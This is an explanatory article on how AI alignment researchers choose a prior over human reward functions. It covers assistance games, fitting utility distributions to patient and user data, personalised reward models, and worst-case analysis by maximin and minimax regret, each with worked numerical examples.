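# Choosing a prior over human reward functions: fitting it to data or searching for the worst case

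## What is a prior over reward functions, and who has to choose one?

An AI system that works for someone usually has to act before it knows exactly what that person wants. Researchers in robotics and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) often handle this by assigning probabilities to the different things the person might want. They write each possibility as a *reward function*, which gives a score to each state of the world or each action. A *prior* over reward functions is the probability distribution over these candidates that the system starts with, before it has observed the person. Someone has to choose that distribution, because the mathematics does not determine it.

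Suppose an assistant has access to a user's calendar and credit card, and the user has mentioned a conference in Lisbon. The assistant finds a cheap, non-refundable flight that leaves at six in the morning and stops twice. The fare expires in an hour. The assistant can book the flight, let it go, or ask the user. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each such situation, and a policy is better the higher the total score it earns.

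*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a problem much like this one. Each flight is a list of four numbers (departure time, duration, stops, price). The user has a hidden weight between −1 and 1 for each feature, and a flight's worth to the user is the weighted sum. Here, as in most models in this field, the reward function is also the user's *utility function*, which ranks and scores outcomes for that person. Choosing a prior then means saying how likely each set of weights is.

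Suppose there are only two kinds of user. Booking the flight is worth +10 to a thrifty user and −30 to a late riser, who will miss the plane, and not booking is worth 0 to both. If company records show that four in five users are thrifty, the prior is 0.8 for thrifty and 0.2 for late riser. The assistant then finds that this user turned down a similar flight. Suppose a thrifty user would do that one time in ten and a late riser nine times in ten. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability that such a user would turn down the flight, which gives 0.08 and 0.18, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The result, called the *posterior*, is about 31 per cent thrifty and 69 per cent late riser. The system in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) also uses speech as evidence, updating its estimate of a customer's weights on carrier, price and other features from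 what the customer says.

This prior gives zero probability to the utility function of a user who has given up flying altogether. That function lies outside the prior's *support*, the set of utility functions to which it gives any probability. No amount of evidence can raise the function's probability, because Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability, which is zero.

### The assistance game

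The usual formal setting for all this is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define its simplest version. It has two players, a human and a robot, and these parts:

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state, given the present state and both actions;
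- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players share;
- a distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

The starting state and θ are drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At every step, the human and the robot both act, see each other's action and receive the same reward.

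The prior over θ is part of P₀, so it helps determine which pair of policies is best, meaning the pair with the highest expected total reward under P₀. It is the robot's starting belief about θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an optimal robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. The prior also affects what the human does. Both players know P₀, so either can work out the robot's posterior for any given human policy (*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, 2026), and the human's best strategy depends on that posterior. A late riser who knew that the assistant expected thrift would deliberately signal a different preference. Real customers don't know the prior in a vendor's code, so this part of the model is an idealisation.

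In a toy example from the 2016 paper, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human values p paperclips and q staples at θp + (1−θ)q, where θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on paperclips. The robot's prior on θ is uniform. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each item if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. If the robot sees two staples, its posterior is uniform from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It should act as though θ were 1/6 and make 90 staples, which are then worth 75, while the mixed batch is worth only 50.

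The uniform prior makes no difference after the human makes two staples, because every θ still possible favours 90 staples. It matters a good deal after the human makes one of each. The uniform prior then gives a mean of 1/2, so the robot makes the mixed batch. A prior that leaned towards staples could put the mean below 4/9, where 90 staples are the better choice, and the same human action would then lead to a different delivery.

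### When the average is enough

The robot uses only the mean of its distribution over reward functions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a short proof that the mean is enough. For a fixed policy and starting state, the expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards of the individual states, w·R, where the weights w depend only on how often, and how soon, the policy visits each state. The average of w·R over many reward functions is w times the average reward function. So the policy that does best on average is the best policy for the average reward function, and the spread of the distribution doesn't affect which policy that is.

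For the assistant that cannot ask and has seen no evidence yet, the expected value of booking is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so it books. It would do the same if every user valued the flight at +2, so nobody could tell from its behavior that one user in five values the flight at −30.

The equivalence fails if the machine can learn more before it commits. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a robot that a person can switch off, makes this point about the standard argument. If the assistant can ask the user before booking, and the interruption subtracts one point, then asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 in the mixed population, because the late risers say no and lose only that point. In the population of identical users, asking is worth 2 − 1 = 1. Booking without asking is worth an average of 2 in both populations, so the assistant should ask in the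 mixed population but book without asking when the users are identical.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) build a language-model assistant on this calculation. It simulates the answers a question might get, estimates how much better it could then act, and asks only if the gain outweighs the burden of asking. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

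The spread also matters if the assistant is averse to risk. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues estimate a distribution over what a designer might have meant by a stated reward. They then plan against bad cases, because maximising the expected reward would discard the uncertainty they had estimated. An assistant could similarly subtract half a standard deviation from each average. The mixed population has a standard deviation of 16, so subtracting 8 would lower the value of booking to −6, and the assistant would not book the fare. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018), a risk-neutral robot plans with its mean estimate, while a risk-averse one avoids things when it has not clearly understood people's preferences about them.

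Whoever plans for the worst case this way has to decide where zero lies on each person's scale, a choice that averaging doesn't require. *Inverse Reward Design* notes that shifting all the features by a constant leaves the expected-reward plan unchanged but can alter a risk-averse one. For example, adding 40 points to every score on the late riser's scale doesn't change the late riser's preferences, and booking still beats letting go by 2 on average. But the worst score for booking rises from −30 to 10, while the worst score for letting go is still 0, so a planner that looks only at worst scores now books.

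### A data-driven prior or a broad slate

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, host Daniel Filan asked Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the 2016 papers, what the right prior was. Filan presumed that the choice would heavily influence the analysis. Hadfield-Menell replied that it depends on the purpose. He said that someone who provides a product to a large population should fit the prior to data, while someone doing worst-case analysis should take as broad a set of possible utilities as they can and look for systems that are "effective against that overall slate".

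He added that much of the analysis of assistance games lacked a rigorous way of developing priors. He thought it was somewhat clearer how to learn a prior for a working product. For analysis, he wanted an account of how environments shape the reward functions we should expect to encounter, which he guessed would take at least a couple of PhD theses. He also thought that much of the difficulty lay in deciding which features of the world the candidate functions can depend on.

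Filan had asked about a probability distribution, but the second half of the reply describes a set. The reply doesn't specify whether a system that is "effective" against this set does well on average across it or never does badly on any member. The words "worst-case analysis" suggest the second meaning, and the two can lead to opposite decisions.

In the trip example, a *fitted prior* takes its weights from records of actual users. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give an average of +2, so the assistant books. A *broad prior* spreads its weight widely because the designer does not want to presume. Equal weights on the two kinds of user give an average of −10, so the assistant does not book. But this caution depends on how the designer lists the users. Suppose the designer divides the thrifty users into nine varieties, all of whom like the flight equally well. Equal weights on the ten entries now give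 +6, and the assistant books, though nobody has learned anything about the users. Because the assistant still acts on an average, enough entries for users who like the flight can outweigh a severe loss to another user.

A *slate* is a list of utility functions, and someone tests the system against all of them. It has no weights, so splitting the thrifty users into nine does not change the entry at −30. Choosing a policy from a slate requires a further rule, such as taking the policy whose lowest score is highest.

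A broad prior differs from a worst-case test, even though the same utility functions can appear in both. The experiments in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave the robot a uniform prior over feature weights from −1 to 1 and tested each condition on 500 randomly drawn reward parameters. Good results there show that a method does well on average over a wide range, but it could still do badly for the worst-off person in that range. A fitted prior can be wide too. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, train an assistant to help people build houses in the game Minecraft and draw the goals from a dataset of houses. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but the assistant trains mostly on houses like those in the dataset.

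Some recent theory uses no prior. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a sequence of human preferences is fixed before play starts, and assigns no probabilities to the possible sequences. Whatever the sequence, its algorithms earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the number of rounds grows. This guarantee depends on learning from the reward after each of many rounds, which an assistant about to buy one non-refundable ticket has had no chance to do.

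### The designer and the analyst

Hadfield-Menell's two cases correspond to two jobs. A designer has to choose an action. Letting the fare expire without booking is also a choice, so the designer needs a way to weigh one kind of user against another, which a prior provides. *The Off-Switch Game* includes such a designer, who knows from market research how customers' tastes vary. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and less when the designer made it more uncertain. This is expected, because the simulations score the robot by the average value it produces over the same customers.

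Whether an analyst needs a fitted prior depends on the claim they want to support about a system. "The average user gains two points" requires one, and it can be true even if one in five users loses thirty points. To support "No user on this list loses more than one point", the analyst needs only the list, but a single user on it who loses more refutes the claim, however rare such users are. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games primarily as a tool for analysis. He did not claim that building today's systems as solutions to such games would by itself reduce existential risk, because he thought current inference methods could not track the necessary uncertainty in systems capable enough to pose a threat.

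A designer who has data must still choose a prior. In his dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) uses "population model" to mean a space of types of people, a distribution over those types, and a model of how each type behaves. He points out that with unlimited data a system can learn how its environment works, but it cannot learn a person's goal without some assumption about how goals produce behaviour. The user who turned down a dawn flight last spring may have been a late riser, or thrifty and busy that day. The company cannot determine which from booking records alone, so even a prior fitted to millions of bookings depends on someone's theory of why people book.

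The choice of prior remains even when nobody writes down a distribution. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may not have a trustworthy model of the prior over what users intend. In their assistant, a language model proposes a small set of possible intents and scores how well each fits the conversation. The language model then serves as the prior, and any intent it doesn't propose gets no weight.

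## Where does a prior over human utilities come from?

One source of a prior is data on other people's utilities. A hospital or company that has measured what earlier patients or customers wanted can treat them as a sample and estimate the distribution they came from. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, showed how to do this for medical decisions. Decision analysts usually questioned every patient from scratch, because patients may value the same outcome differently. Chajewska and Koller treated a patient's utility for an outcome as a random variable, like blood pressure, and estimated how it varies across a population.

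Their example was prenatal testing, where a pregnant woman could choose an early test for Down's syndrome, a later test, or neither. Both tests increase the risk of miscarriage. The early test increases it more but is also more accurate. The value of an outcome may depend on which test she had, whether the fetus has the syndrome, whether and how she lost the pregnancy, what she knew about the fetus, and whether she can have a successful pregnancy later. These five attributes combine into 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour, so a complete interview would take more than six hours. Practitioners also reported that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions.

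### Fitting a distribution to 51 women

The model describes how a woman's answers arise. She belongs to one of several subpopulations, or types, and each type makes up some share of the population. Women of the same type break their utility into the same parts, each of which depends on only a few attributes:

u(x) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + …

Here x is an outcome, and each c is the portion of x that one part of the utility depends on. This *factoring* can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Four attributes with three values each give 81 outcomes. If utility is the sum of one part that depends on attribute A, one that depends on B and C, and one that depends on C and D, then 17 numbers determine all 81 utilities.

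Those numbers are the woman's weights. Within each type, the weights follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), with an average for each weight and a covariance that describes which weights tend to rise and fall together. Her stated utility for an outcome is the value her weights imply plus random noise. Without the noise, the model would have to fit her mistakes in a long interview as if they were real preferences.

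The records contain only the answers, so an algorithm has to infer each woman's type and weights along with the distribution. Chajewska and Koller used *expectation-maximization*, which alternates between two steps until the estimates stop changing. The first step treats the current estimate of the distribution as correct and calculates how probable each type is for each woman and what her weights are likely to be. The second step re-estimates the distribution, counting each woman towards every type in proportion to its probability for her. Suppose two equally common types have average utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for some outcome, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. A woman who answers 0.7 belongs to the 0.9 type with probability 0.82, so she counts as 0.82 of a member when the algorithm recalculates that type's average and as 0.18 of a member when it recalculates the other's.

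The algorithm also needs a prior over the averages, covariances and shares, which keeps the estimates stable when there are few records. So even a fitted prior depends on another prior, whose influence shrinks as the number of records grows.

Chajewska and Koller fitted their prior to data from a study at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. They kept the 51 of 70 participants who completed the interview, which covered 22 outcomes. If the 19 who did not finish had different preferences, the prior does not reflect those preferences.

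The interviewers measured each woman's utilities by two methods. In a *standard gamble*, she chooses between getting an outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Her utility for the outcome is the p at which she is indifferent. On a *visual analogue scale*, she marks a point on a line between worst and best. Researchers already knew that the two methods give very different numbers, so Chajewska and Koller treated the answers as separate databases and fitted a model to each. This produced two priors for the same 51 women. Interviewing more women would make both priors more precise but might not bring them closer together, so the designer would still have to decide which answers to count as utility.

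In both databases, a model with three types scored better than models with one or two. Chajewska and Koller cautioned that they had too few women to establish the true structure, and their tests on an artificial problem with only 12 outcomes support this. When all the simulated people were of one type, the algorithm recovered a fully additive utility function from at most 2 samples, which Chajewska and Koller attributed to the method's bias towards simple structures. It needed 100 to 750 samples for a partly factored function and 200 to 500 for an unfactored one. When there were two types, samples of 10 to 100 people always produced one additive type and one unfactored type, regardless of the true structure. The algorithm needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to get the structure right or nearly right. The real problem was harder and the sample had 51 women, so the three types could easily be an artefact.

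### Asking the next patient fewer questions

Even a rough prior can shorten an interview. The simplest way is factoring, which leaves a new patient only as many questions to answer as there are weights. The interviewer can also use the prior to smooth out noisy answers and to spot a patient whose answers are very unusual, then ask that patient a few more questions to rule out a mistake.

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) also uses the prior to choose the questions. Its program finds the medical strategy that is best on average under its current distribution over the patient's utilities. It then estimates how much utility she would lose, on average, by following that strategy instead of the one that is best for her. If the expected loss is small enough, the program stops and recommends that strategy. Otherwise it asks the question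 that would most improve the decision. Each question is a single gamble with a fixed probability p, and the answer shows whether her utility for one outcome is above or below p.

Suppose one strategy is worth 0.5 to every patient, and the alternative is worth u, which varies between patients. If the prior on u is uniform between 0 and 1, both strategies are worth 0.5 on average. Asking whether u exceeds 0.5 raises the expected utility to 0.625, because half the patients say yes and then get an average of 0.75 from the alternative. Asking whether u exceeds 0.9 raises it only to 0.545. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when utilities for different outcomes are independent, the best cut-off is always a point where two strategies tie, so the program has only a few candidates to check.

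If records of earlier patients put u between 0.7 and 0.9 for everyone, the alternative is best for every patient the prior allows for. The question then has no value, so the program skips it. This saves time for typical patients, but a patient whose u is 0.2 gets the wrong recommendation because the program never asks her the question that would have revealed the error.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on the same 51 women, fitting the prior to four-fifths of them and questioning the rest. With a looser stopping rule, it asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age. The average loss was at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest loss for any woman was 0.28. With a stricter rule, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average, the average loss was at most 0.015, and the largest was 0.087. The researchers had too little data to learn anything more complex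 than a single Gaussian with no correlations, so the program kept the interviews short without modelling subpopulations.

A designer can also use data from earlier users without estimating a distribution. Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2001), in *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*, proposed finding the earlier user whose known preferences are closest to a new user's and using that person's preferences as the new user's defaults. They define the distance between two people as the probability that the two would rank a randomly chosen pair of options differently. This method doesn't assume Gaussian distributions or user types, but it works well only if the database contains someone similar to the new user.

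### Learning a prior from demonstrations

Robots often have to learn what people want by watching them act. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from these demonstrations. But with only one or two demonstrations, many reward functions fit equally well, especially if the robot works from camera images and its reward function is a large neural network.

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use demonstrations of other tasks to narrow down the likely reward functions for a new one. They assume that people are exponentially more likely to follow a path with a higher total reward. For each training task, they divide the demonstrations into two groups. The algorithm starts from shared parameters θ of a neural network that represents the reward function, and takes a few small steps that make the first group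 of demonstrations more probable. It then checks how well the adjusted reward function explains the second group, and changes θ so that the same procedure would have worked better. After training on many tasks, a few steps from θ, using a few demonstrations, lead to a good reward function for a new task.

A starting point acts as a prior because a few small steps cannot go far from it. Suppose a reward function has a single weight that starts at 0, the value that best fits the new demonstrations alone is 4, and the algorithm moves a quarter of the way, to 1. A Bayesian with a Gaussian prior centred on 0 would also arrive at 1 if the prior's variance were a third of the variance of the noise in the demonstrations. The match is exact only in simple cases like this one. In a large network the prior is implicit, and nobody can read off the probability of a particular reward function.

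Xu and colleagues learned reward functions from images in two domains, with far fewer demonstrations than existing methods needed. Their method assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. In their example, a robot moving around a home has a destination that changes from task to task, but avoiding obstacles and keeping a reasonable distance from people are always desirable. A robot trained on such tasks starts near reward functions that favour keeping a distance, which helps when it has to fetch something from the kitchen but is a handicap when it has to help someone out of a chair.

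### Reward models for individual users

Developers of language models often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of responses, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The standard formula gives the probability that someone prefers response A to response B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. Developers usually fit one r to everybody. If 70 per cent of users always want the short answer and 30 per cent always want the long one, the fitted scores differ by about 0.85 in favour of the short answer. This describes a mild preference that none of the users has.

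Personalised reward models add a variable for the user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) treats users as draws from a distribution and compares a game in which the system picks a response before learning who the user is with one in which it picks afterwards. With the 70/30 split, the system satisfies 70 per cent of users in the first game and could satisfy all of them in the second. If 95 per cent of users agreed, knowing the user could add only 5 percentage points. The possible gain depends on how much people disagree, which varies considerably between datasets.

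Much of the recent work builds on *variational preference learning*, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). A list of numbers, z, represents the user. An encoder network takes some of the user's past choices and outputs a Gaussian distribution over z, and a decoder network takes z and a response and outputs a score. Training adjusts both networks to predict the user's other choices, with a penalty for moving the distribution over z away from a prior, usually a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), which extends the approach to data held by separate clients, also includes a standard Gaussian in its formulation.

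The Gaussian is a convention, but the resulting prior over reward functions depends on data, because the decoder learns from the choices of real or simulated users how to turn each z into a reward function. For example, if it learns to give long answers high scores for positive z and low scores for negative z, the standard Gaussian implies that half of users like long answers.

Poddar and colleagues compare using the system to answering a short survey, with two to eight questions for each new user. In simulated control tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed for the same performance. The language experiments used simulated users, each of whom judged responses by a single criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. The researchers removed the pairs on which all users agreed, which leaves the most room for personalisation to help.

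Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the method can fail without any obvious sign. The decoder can predict many choices from the responses alone, so training may lead it to ignore z and give every user the same scores. The prior then puts all its probability on a single reward function, and no answer from a new user can change the predictions. Kim and Kim detect this *collapse* by reversing all of a user's choices to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes. After a collapse, the encoder outputs almost the same z for both users. Without one, the two users' average z values are mirror images, and Kim and Kim's remedy is to train the encoder to make them so. Training can also break down outright, as in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), where the encoder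 produced invalid numbers in two simulated control environments.

Tests on real people have shown smaller gains. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, give each user a set of weights on a few shared reward functions (two in their main experiments). They adapt Xu and colleagues' approach to users instead of tasks, learning starting weights that work well for a new user after one small step based on that user's choices. They tested it on PRISM, a dataset in which people compare language models' replies in conversation, and on judgments of summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often various models correctly predicted which of two responses a user preferred.

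| Study | Users | One shared model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues | Simulated, two types | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Poddar and colleagues | Simulated, four types | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Kim and Kim, using the 2024 method | Simulated, four types | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| Kim and Kim, using their own method | Simulated, four types | 57.1% | 61.6% |
| Cai and colleagues | 1,287 PRISM participants | 64.4% | 64.9% |
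| Cai and colleagues | 40 judges of Reddit summaries | 67.8% | 68.8% |

The studies used different language models and different test pairs, so only scores in the same row can be compared fairly. Cai and colleagues' method reached 65.3 per cent on PRISM when they built it on a newer reward model, which accounts for part of the improvement. Modelling 1,287 people individually raised the score by only half a point. Either the participants mostly agree about which replies are good, or their few choices give too little information about how they differ.

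There is some evidence that one person's comparisons carry too little information on their own. According to *EXACT* (2026), PRISM has about 19.5 comparisons per user on average, and only about ten for some. *EXACT* trained a separate reward model for each of ten users, and accuracy was between 50 and 59 per cent, depending on the underlying language model. That is little better than guessing, and it shows why a designer needs other people's choices to interpret one person's. On the Reddit data, Cai and colleagues allowed 50 comparisons for each new user, and *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* used 60, both more than most customers would answer before getting any help.

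Reward models may also misuse the choices they have. One common approach puts the user's past comparisons in the model's prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, swapped the labels on these comparisons so that the prompt described a user with the opposite tastes. On average, about 86 per cent of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The comparisons did have some effect, since including them raised accuracy on one training set from 48 to 97 per cent. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the topics a user had asked about. Their alternative makes a small change to the model's parameters for each past choice, and reversing the choice reverses the change. It beat the best earlier methods by up to 5.85 percentage points.

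A prior can do well on average and still fit some people badly. For the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, the method of Cai and colleagues was right only about 38 per cent of the time, even though its training gives extra weight to users whose choices are hard to predict. Chance alone could produce a figure this low. If each user contributes about ten test comparisons (roughly half the average in PRISM) and the model's true accuracy is 65 per cent for everyone, the unluckiest tenth of users would average about 37 per cent. Finding out whether the model really fails some people would take many more choices from each person.

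Making language models more capable does not by itself remove the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026) found that Gemini-3-Flash, the best of the frontier models it tested, did not exceed 76 per cent accuracy in any domain, while a check with an ideal judge gave nearly perfect accuracy. More capable models have appeared since, but the benchmark found no consistent link between a model's size and its success with individual preferences.

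All these methods also depend on the assumption that Xu and colleagues made about tasks. Cai and colleagues randomly split the PRISM participants into a group whose choices they used for training and a group that was new to the model, and accuracy was almost identical for both. This is good evidence that the prior also fits other people like the participants, but it doesn't show how well the prior would fit a population recruited in another way.

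### Goals taken from houses that people built

Laidlaw and colleagues needed a prior over complete buildings for their Minecraft assistant, and interviews would have been an impractical way to get one. A goal in their game is a three-dimensional grid that specifies the type of block at every position. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible grids, and most are jumbles that no player would want.

Laidlaw and colleagues took realistic goals from CraftAssist, an earlier study in which participants built any house they liked. The houses had to fit in a space of 9 by 8 by 8 blocks. Many were larger, so the researchers shrank those that were up to twice that size. They then split the houses into a training set and a test set. At the start of each round of training, the simulated human saw a random house from the training set, but the assistant did not.

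A list of houses, taken literally as a prior, gives zero probability to every house not on it. The assistant's neural network avoids this by learning to predict the rest of a house from what the human has built so far. Those predictions can be right even for houses it has never seen. On test houses, a simulated human working alone completed 71 per cent of the building with 200 block placements and removals. Together, the human and the assistant completed 80 per cent, and the human needed 158 placements and removals.

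The test houses came from the same study, though, and went through the same resizing. The prior also leaves out anyone whose idea of a house was more than twice the permitted size. A researcher had asked the participants to build a house, so the prior may be poor for a player who wants a bridge.

### Starting without data on users

A machine may have no records of anyone like its user. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, pointed out that it can still learn from the state of its surroundings when someone switches it on, because people have usually already arranged them to suit themselves. For each candidate reward function, the method adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the observed state, assuming that a person with those preferences had been acting there. It favours the reward functions under which that state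 was likely.

Suppose a robot finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room. Someone who cares about the vase has a 1 per cent chance of breaking it each time they cross the room, and someone who doesn't care has a 20 per cent chance. After ten crossings, the vase has a 90 per cent chance of being intact if the person cares about it and an 11 per cent chance if they don't. If the robot started with even odds, it should now be about 89 per cent confident that the person cares. After a single crossing, it should be only 55 per cent confident.

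The robot can thus learn something before it meets the user, but only by assuming how vases break, how long people have been using the room, and how they choose their routes. The designer must still supply the even odds that the robot started with.

At this point designers often choose a convenient formula. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform distribution for a designer who knows nothing about the rewards. They suggested a Gaussian or similar peaked distribution if most states probably have rewards near zero, and a distribution with most of its weight at low values and some at high ones if the task is to reach a goal. Each of these except the uniform distribution is openly based on a belief about the world.

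### Uniform over what?

A uniform prior also builds in a belief, because a designer can describe the same preferences with different numbers. Suppose a traveller's utility depends on price and comfort, with weight w on price and 1 − w on comfort. If w is uniform between 0 and 1, it has a 10 per cent probability of exceeding 0.9.

Another designer may prefer to think in ratios, such as whether price matters twice or nine times as much as comfort. A natural scale for ratios is the *log-odds*, ln(w/(1 − w)), on which every doubling of the ratio covers the same distance. If the log-odds are uniform between −5 and 5, the probability that w exceeds 0.9 becomes 28 per cent, because a weight of 0.9 corresponds to ln 9, or about 2.2, and the part of the range above it has length 2.8 out of 10. The limits are also arbitrary, and changing them to −10 and 10 would raise the probability to 39 per cent.

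The choice can reverse a decision. Suppose a dawn flight with three stops is worth +20 to any traveller whose weight w on price is above 0.9, and −4 to everyone else. With a uniform prior on w, booking has an expected value of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 4 = −1.6, so the assistant does not book the flight. With a uniform prior on the log-odds of w between −5 and 5, the expected value is about +2.7, so the assistant books it. Neither designer has any information about the traveller, and both could describe their prior as uniform.

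The number of features also affects how many users have strong views under the prior. Suppose each feature has an independent weight, uniform between −1 and 1, and a weight is extreme if its size exceeds 0.9. The share of users with at least one extreme weight is then 10 per cent with one feature and 65 per cent with ten. A designer who adds features to avoid leaving anything out therefore makes strong views much more common, perhaps without noticing.

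The same difficulty appears when a designer has some answers from a user and wants to remain neutral about the rest. Ha and colleagues average uniformly over all the utility functions consistent with what they know. In one example, they know how a person values each of two attributes separately, but not the two constants that set how much each attribute counts. Averaging uniformly over the constants gives a different result from averaging uniformly over their ratio. Ha and colleagues also have to choose which options to include in their measure of distance, because the probability that two people disagree depends on that choice. They describe it as a subtle issue.

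A designer can at least check what a prior implies before using it, by drawing a few hundred utility functions at random and seeing which choices they lead to. One traveller in ten would want the three-stop flight under the prior that is uniform in w, compared with more than one in four under the prior that is uniform in log-odds. An airline booking agent could probably say which figure is closer to the truth, even without an opinion about log-odds.

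## How does an analyst search over a broad set of utilities?

An analyst who cannot defend any particular weights can leave them out and use only a slate, a set U of utility functions that the analyst considers possible. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, call this *strict* uncertainty, meaning that the user's utility function is in the set but nobody knows how likely each member is. The set can be a short list, such as the thrifty user and the late riser, or an infinite one, such as every combination of flight weights between −1 and 1.

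Let u(π) be the total utility that policy π earns on average when the user's utility function is u. This averages over chance events, such as delays, and over any coin the system tosses, but not over users. A *maximin* policy is one whose lowest score across the slate is as high as possible. It solves

max over π of [ min over u in U of u(π) ].

The other common rule looks at losses. The *regret* of π under u is the utility the user loses because the system didn't follow the policy that is best for u:

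R(π, u) = [ max over π′ of u(π′) ] − u(π).

A *minimax regret* policy makes the largest regret across the slate as small as possible:

min over π of [ max over u in U of R(π, u) ].

The two rules disagree about the six o'clock flight, where asking the user costs one point.

| Action | Thrifty user | Late riser | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 10 | −30 | −30 | 30 |
| Let the fare go | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
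| Ask first | 9 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Under maximin, the assistant passes up the fare, because asking would leave the late riser one point worse off. Under minimax regret, it asks, because asking leaves no user more than one point worse off, while passing up the fare leaves the thrifty user ten points worse off.

Each rule describes a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an adversary who has seen it picks a utility function from the set. In the maximin game, the adversary picks the function that gives the policy its lowest score. In the regret game, the adversary also picks a rival policy, and the designer's loss is the rival's score minus the score of the designer's policy.

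Randomizing can help the designer because the adversary sees the policy but not the outcome of any coin toss in it. Suppose the assistant cannot ask and books with probability 1/4. The thrifty user's regret is then 3/4 × 10 = 7.5 and the late riser's is 1/4 × 30 = 7.5, so the worst-case regret is 7.5, compared with 10 if the assistant never books. Randomizing doesn't help under maximin, because any chance of booking pushes the late riser's expected score below zero. An adversary who had to move first would choose a *least favourable prior* over the users, the one under which the best policy does worst.

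### Finding the worst reward function

With two users, an analyst can fill in the table by hand. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) shows how to find a minimax regret policy when the slate is infinite. A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of step-by-step planning: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each action in each state. Regan and Boutilier assume the designer knows all of these except the rewards. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function that fits what the designer does know about the rewards, which might come from limits set by an expert, a user's answers or observed behaviour.

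In the first experiments, a problem had ten states and five actions, so there were 50 rewards, each with a lower and an upper limit. For any pair of policies, the difference in score is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the adversary only needs to consider the corners of the set, where every reward is at one of its limits. But 50 rewards give 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵, too many to list.

Their algorithm builds a list of only those reward functions that matter:

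1. Find the policy with the smallest largest regret against the pairs on the list, each of which consists of a reward function and a rival policy. The list can start empty.
2. Search the whole feasible set for the reward function and rival policy that cause this policy the most regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the one calculated in step 1, stop. Otherwise, add the pair to the list and return to step 1.

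In the flight example, the algorithm might start with booking. The adversary responds with the late riser, who would rather have let the fare go, and the regret is 30. Letting the fare go has no regret against the late riser alone, so the assistant switches to that. The adversary then responds with the thrifty user, and the regret is 10. The best policy against both users is to ask, which has a maximum regret of 1. The adversary cannot find a user who would make the regret higher, so the algorithm stops.

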